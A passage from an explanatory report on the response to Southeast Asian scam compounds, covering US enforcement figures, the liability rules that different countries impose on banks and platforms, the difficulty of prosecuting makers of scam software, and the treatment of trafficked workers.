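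A single worker may use dozens of accounts. If each worker had 50, the 1.4 million accounts would belong to 28,000 workers, roughly a tenth of the UN's estimate for the region. Replacing the accounts takes time and money, though bulk sellers and software that preserves conversations make it easier. Nobody has published how many of the scammers were back online a month later.

The companies also froze $3.8 million in cryptocurrency. At the State Department's estimated rate of loss for 2025, scam centres in the region take that much from Americans in less than two hours. Thai police arrested seven people. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies and Law Enforcement Join Forces* (2026) reports more than 60 arrests, but that figure covers two weeks and includes a second round of work in Bangkok.

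The Strike Force has frozen much more money through its own cases. The Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force* puts the total at $1.08 billion by 24 November 2026, about 6% of estimated losses for 2025. When AP asked in the summer how much, if any, of the $832 million frozen by then had gone back to victims, a spokesperson could not say.

In April 2026 the Strike Force announced charges against two people accused of running a compound in Myanmar and seized 503 fraudulent web domains. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information that helps recover the proceeds of fraud at Tai Chang. In September the Strike Force acted against Xinbi Guarantee, a marketplace like Tudou, and froze $52 million in one day, according to the Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026).

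Larger totals are worldwide, and none gives a separate figure for Myanmar. The Justice Department (2026) counts more than 400 cases against over 800 defendants since March. Pointer (2026) reports in *Blanche* that the FBI says it has disrupted or dismantled 29 compounds on four continents. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the department had "recovered" over $8 billion in intended losses. An intended loss is what a fraudster meant to take, so the figure may include money that never left the victims' accounts.

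The gangs have also spread to other continents. Alaska Native News' *Scam Center Strike Force Expands Reach to Target Global Crime Syndicates* reports that prosecutors believe one group opened compounds in Madagascar in early 2025, after police action in Cambodia. The Strike Force expanded its work worldwide in October 2026.

In Operation Level Up, FBI agents look for people whom scammers are currently defrauding and call to warn them. This doesn't require closing a compound, and a warned target can stop paying at once, even if the compound has moved. The FBI says it has warned about 11,000 people and prevented more than $690 million in losses, or around $63,000 each, which is an estimate of what they would otherwise have paid. In November the US government opened a Threat Disruption Center in Virginia to speed up such work. Companies can use the center's information to pause payments or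 close accounts, but they act independently under their own terms of service, according to Help Net Security's *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* (2026).

### Voluntary help and legal duties

A company that ignores the Strike Force's invitations generally faces no penalty. American banks are rarely liable for payments that a customer authorised, even if a scammer tricked the customer into making them. US law gives social media companies broad protection from liability for what users post, including scams. AP reports that several other governments have started to shift some of the cost to companies.

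| Place | Companies covered | Duty | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Financial services companies | Generally reimburse customers tricked into paying scammers | They bear the loss |
| European Union | Financial institutions (rules still being introduced) | Have adequate protection against fraud | Possible liability for the stolen money |
| European Union | Online platforms | Act quickly on reported scams and reduce fraud | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
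| Australia | Financial institutions, telecoms and digital platforms | Prevent scams and respond to them | Fines or compensation to victims |
| Singapore | Banks and telecoms | Apply required safeguards | May have to repay victims of certain phishing scams |
| United States | No general duty to prevent scams | Voluntary cooperation | Usually none |

The British rule is the simplest for victims, who generally do not have to show that their bank was careless. It gives banks a strong reason to question unusual payments, but it also slows some transfers and requires more staff. In Singapore, a company pays only if it failed to apply the required safeguards. Singapore's police can also temporarily restrict a person's bank transfers if they believe a scammer is deceiving that person. That could have helped Alice Lin, who kept sending money after her bankers had asked about it.

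These rules only partly fit pig-butchering. Singapore's repayment scheme covers certain phishing scams, so someone who willingly invested on Ella's advice would probably get nothing from it. Bank rules also protect targets much less once they have bought cryptocurrency, because most banking safeguards don't apply to it.

AP mentions no duties for AI model suppliers in its account of these laws. A regulator might treat a public chatbot as a digital platform, but KT's requests to a model are not posts that a user could report. The laws fit Starlink more closely because it is a telecoms service, but a law that protects Australian customers from scam calls and texts would not obviously oblige SpaceX to disconnect a dish in Myanmar. Lawmakers could reach the technology that Koorimannil used only by imposing duties on companies for harm that their services help to cause abroad.

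Congress is considering more than a dozen bills on scams. One would create a single website for complaints. Another would require disclosure of AI-generated audio and images, which might help with faked video calls but would not cover a translated text message. The Tax Relief for Fraud Victims Act would let victims deduct their losses, so that people like Simon would not owe tax on savings they had withdrawn and lost. None of these bills, as AP describes them, would require OpenAI or SpaceX to look for scammers. PBS News reported in May that a congressional committee had urged telecoms companies to do more.

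### Who should bear the cost

Sascha Meinrath's point that facilitating scams costs companies nothing is also an argument for holding them liable. Suppose checking customers more carefully would cost a server company $50,000 a year and prevent $2 million in theft (these figures are invented). The public would gain far more than the checks cost, but the company would only lose money. If it were liable for 5% of the theft, spending $50,000 on checks would save it $100,000 in liability.

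The internet carriers reply that they can't see what their customers send, and it would be unfair to fine them for missing Ella's encrypted messages. JPMorgan Chase said its bankers had questioned Lin about her payments and given her written warnings, and that it settled her lawsuit because of the cost of fighting it. Tether, which issues the most widely used stablecoin, refused an FBI request to freeze money stolen from Brian Glick, who had lost $575,000. The company said the money had mixed with other users' funds within hours.

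Liability can also make companies too cautious. SpaceX had no legal duty to cut off service in July 2026, yet its cut-offs disconnected hospitals and air-raid lookouts as well as scammers. If it had to compensate Simon, it might disconnect all of Myanmar.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this problem. A company would be liable only if it received specific, credible evidence, such as a compound's coordinates or the name of a scam tool, and failed to investigate within a set time. The carrier would not have to read anyone's messages, and a hospital could contest a mistaken cut-off. Meinrath's incentive would still apply where companies have the least excuse. Small companies would need help with the paperwork, and scammers would still find some that ignored the duty.

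### Why software makers are hard to prosecute

To convict KT's developers, a prosecutor would usually have to prove that they knew about the fraud and meant to help it. Selling a translation program that criminals also use is not enough. American courts are cautious about holding companies liable for aiding their users' crimes, even in civil cases. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use their services and failing to remove the group.

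In the Madagascar case, investigators say the alleged leader's phones contained scripts telling workers that they were committing "an emotional scam", which is strong evidence of intent. A software vendor has no need to write such scripts, and the payments that TRM Labs traced to 007TG don't show what its staff knew about their customers.

Prosecutors also need a defendant they can identify and reach. Nobody has publicly identified KT's developers, and HiSeven was in Singapore with offices in several other countries. American investigators would need foreign police to seize the servers and question the staff before the company shut down. 007TG closed within weeks of the Strike Force's founding.

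Sanctions are easier to impose than a criminal conviction because the US Treasury does not have to convince a jury. It can sanction anyone who has given "technological support" to certain kinds of online fraud. In May 2025 it sanctioned Funnull, a computer infrastructure company in the Philippines. It could do the same to a scam software vendor, though an anonymous one could reopen under another name. It could also wrongly sanction honest developers, who may have to challenge the decision after losing their banks and customers.

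### Workers who were forced to commit fraud

The non-punishment principle is that states should not punish trafficked people for crimes their traffickers made them commit. The UN human rights office included it in its 2002 trafficking guidelines. The Council of Europe's 2005 convention requires member states to allow for it in their law. South-East Asian governments adopted a weaker version in 2015, which asks them to consider, in appropriate cases, not holding victims liable for acts directly related to the trafficking.

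The principle does not excuse everyone who worked in a compound. Five Ethiopians on one KK Park team chose to look for another scam company after the raid, according to a Filipino colleague. They may have wanted the money, or they may have had debts and no way home. A worker can arrive as a captive and later become a supervisor who beats others. Investigators therefore have to find out what each person could have refused to do, which takes interviews, interpreters and time.

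Records from the compounds can help trafficked workers defend themselves. The alleged Madagascar leader's phone held a list of employees with their passport details, salaries and punishments. A similar file from Tai Chang could support a worker's claim that his bosses had fined him and kept his passport. When soldiers crush a compound's computers, they may destroy the best evidence for a captive's defence as well as the evidence against his boss.

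People who reach Thailand have been treated unevenly in practice. On 2 October 2026, rescuers handed Thai police two Japanese men whom traffickers had forced to work in Payathonzu. Thai forces arrested 41 people who crossed the river during the November raid on Myawaddy. Karen News reports that they are in immigration detention and face legal action, but not whether anyone has checked if they were trafficked. Captives have less reason to escape if officials treat people who flee as illegal migrants.

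In Madagascar, about 20 people from Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and Zimbabwe were in custody in November. The head of the police crime unit said that their boss had taken passports from most of them and that the gang had forced them to scam. Despite this, several remained in detention, while 11 Chinese nationals arrested in the same crackdown had reportedly left prison in August, according to IANS's *Chinese scam networks shift operations from Cambodia to Madagascar amid crackdown*.

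No one has published a reliable count of the people still held in Myanmar in 2026. The UN's figure of at least 120,000 is three years old. More than 7,000 workers were freed in early 2025, and about 1,500 left KK Park through Thailand that autumn. Together, these two groups equal about 7% of the UN's figure, and recruiters have been bringing in new people since. The FBI says it has helped to free more than 2,200 trafficking victims worldwide.

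Estimates for individual countries are more recent but no more certain. Winston Casio, a former Philippine official, said in November that up to 1,500 Filipinos might still be trapped in Myanmar and that 335 had returned home, according to Khaleej Times' *Up to 1,500 Filipinos still trapped in Myanmar scam hubs* (2026). His estimate came from a civil society group in Bangkok, and he was still trying to verify the reports with the authorities. A contact in Myawaddy had told him that some of the Filipinos were hiding in forests.
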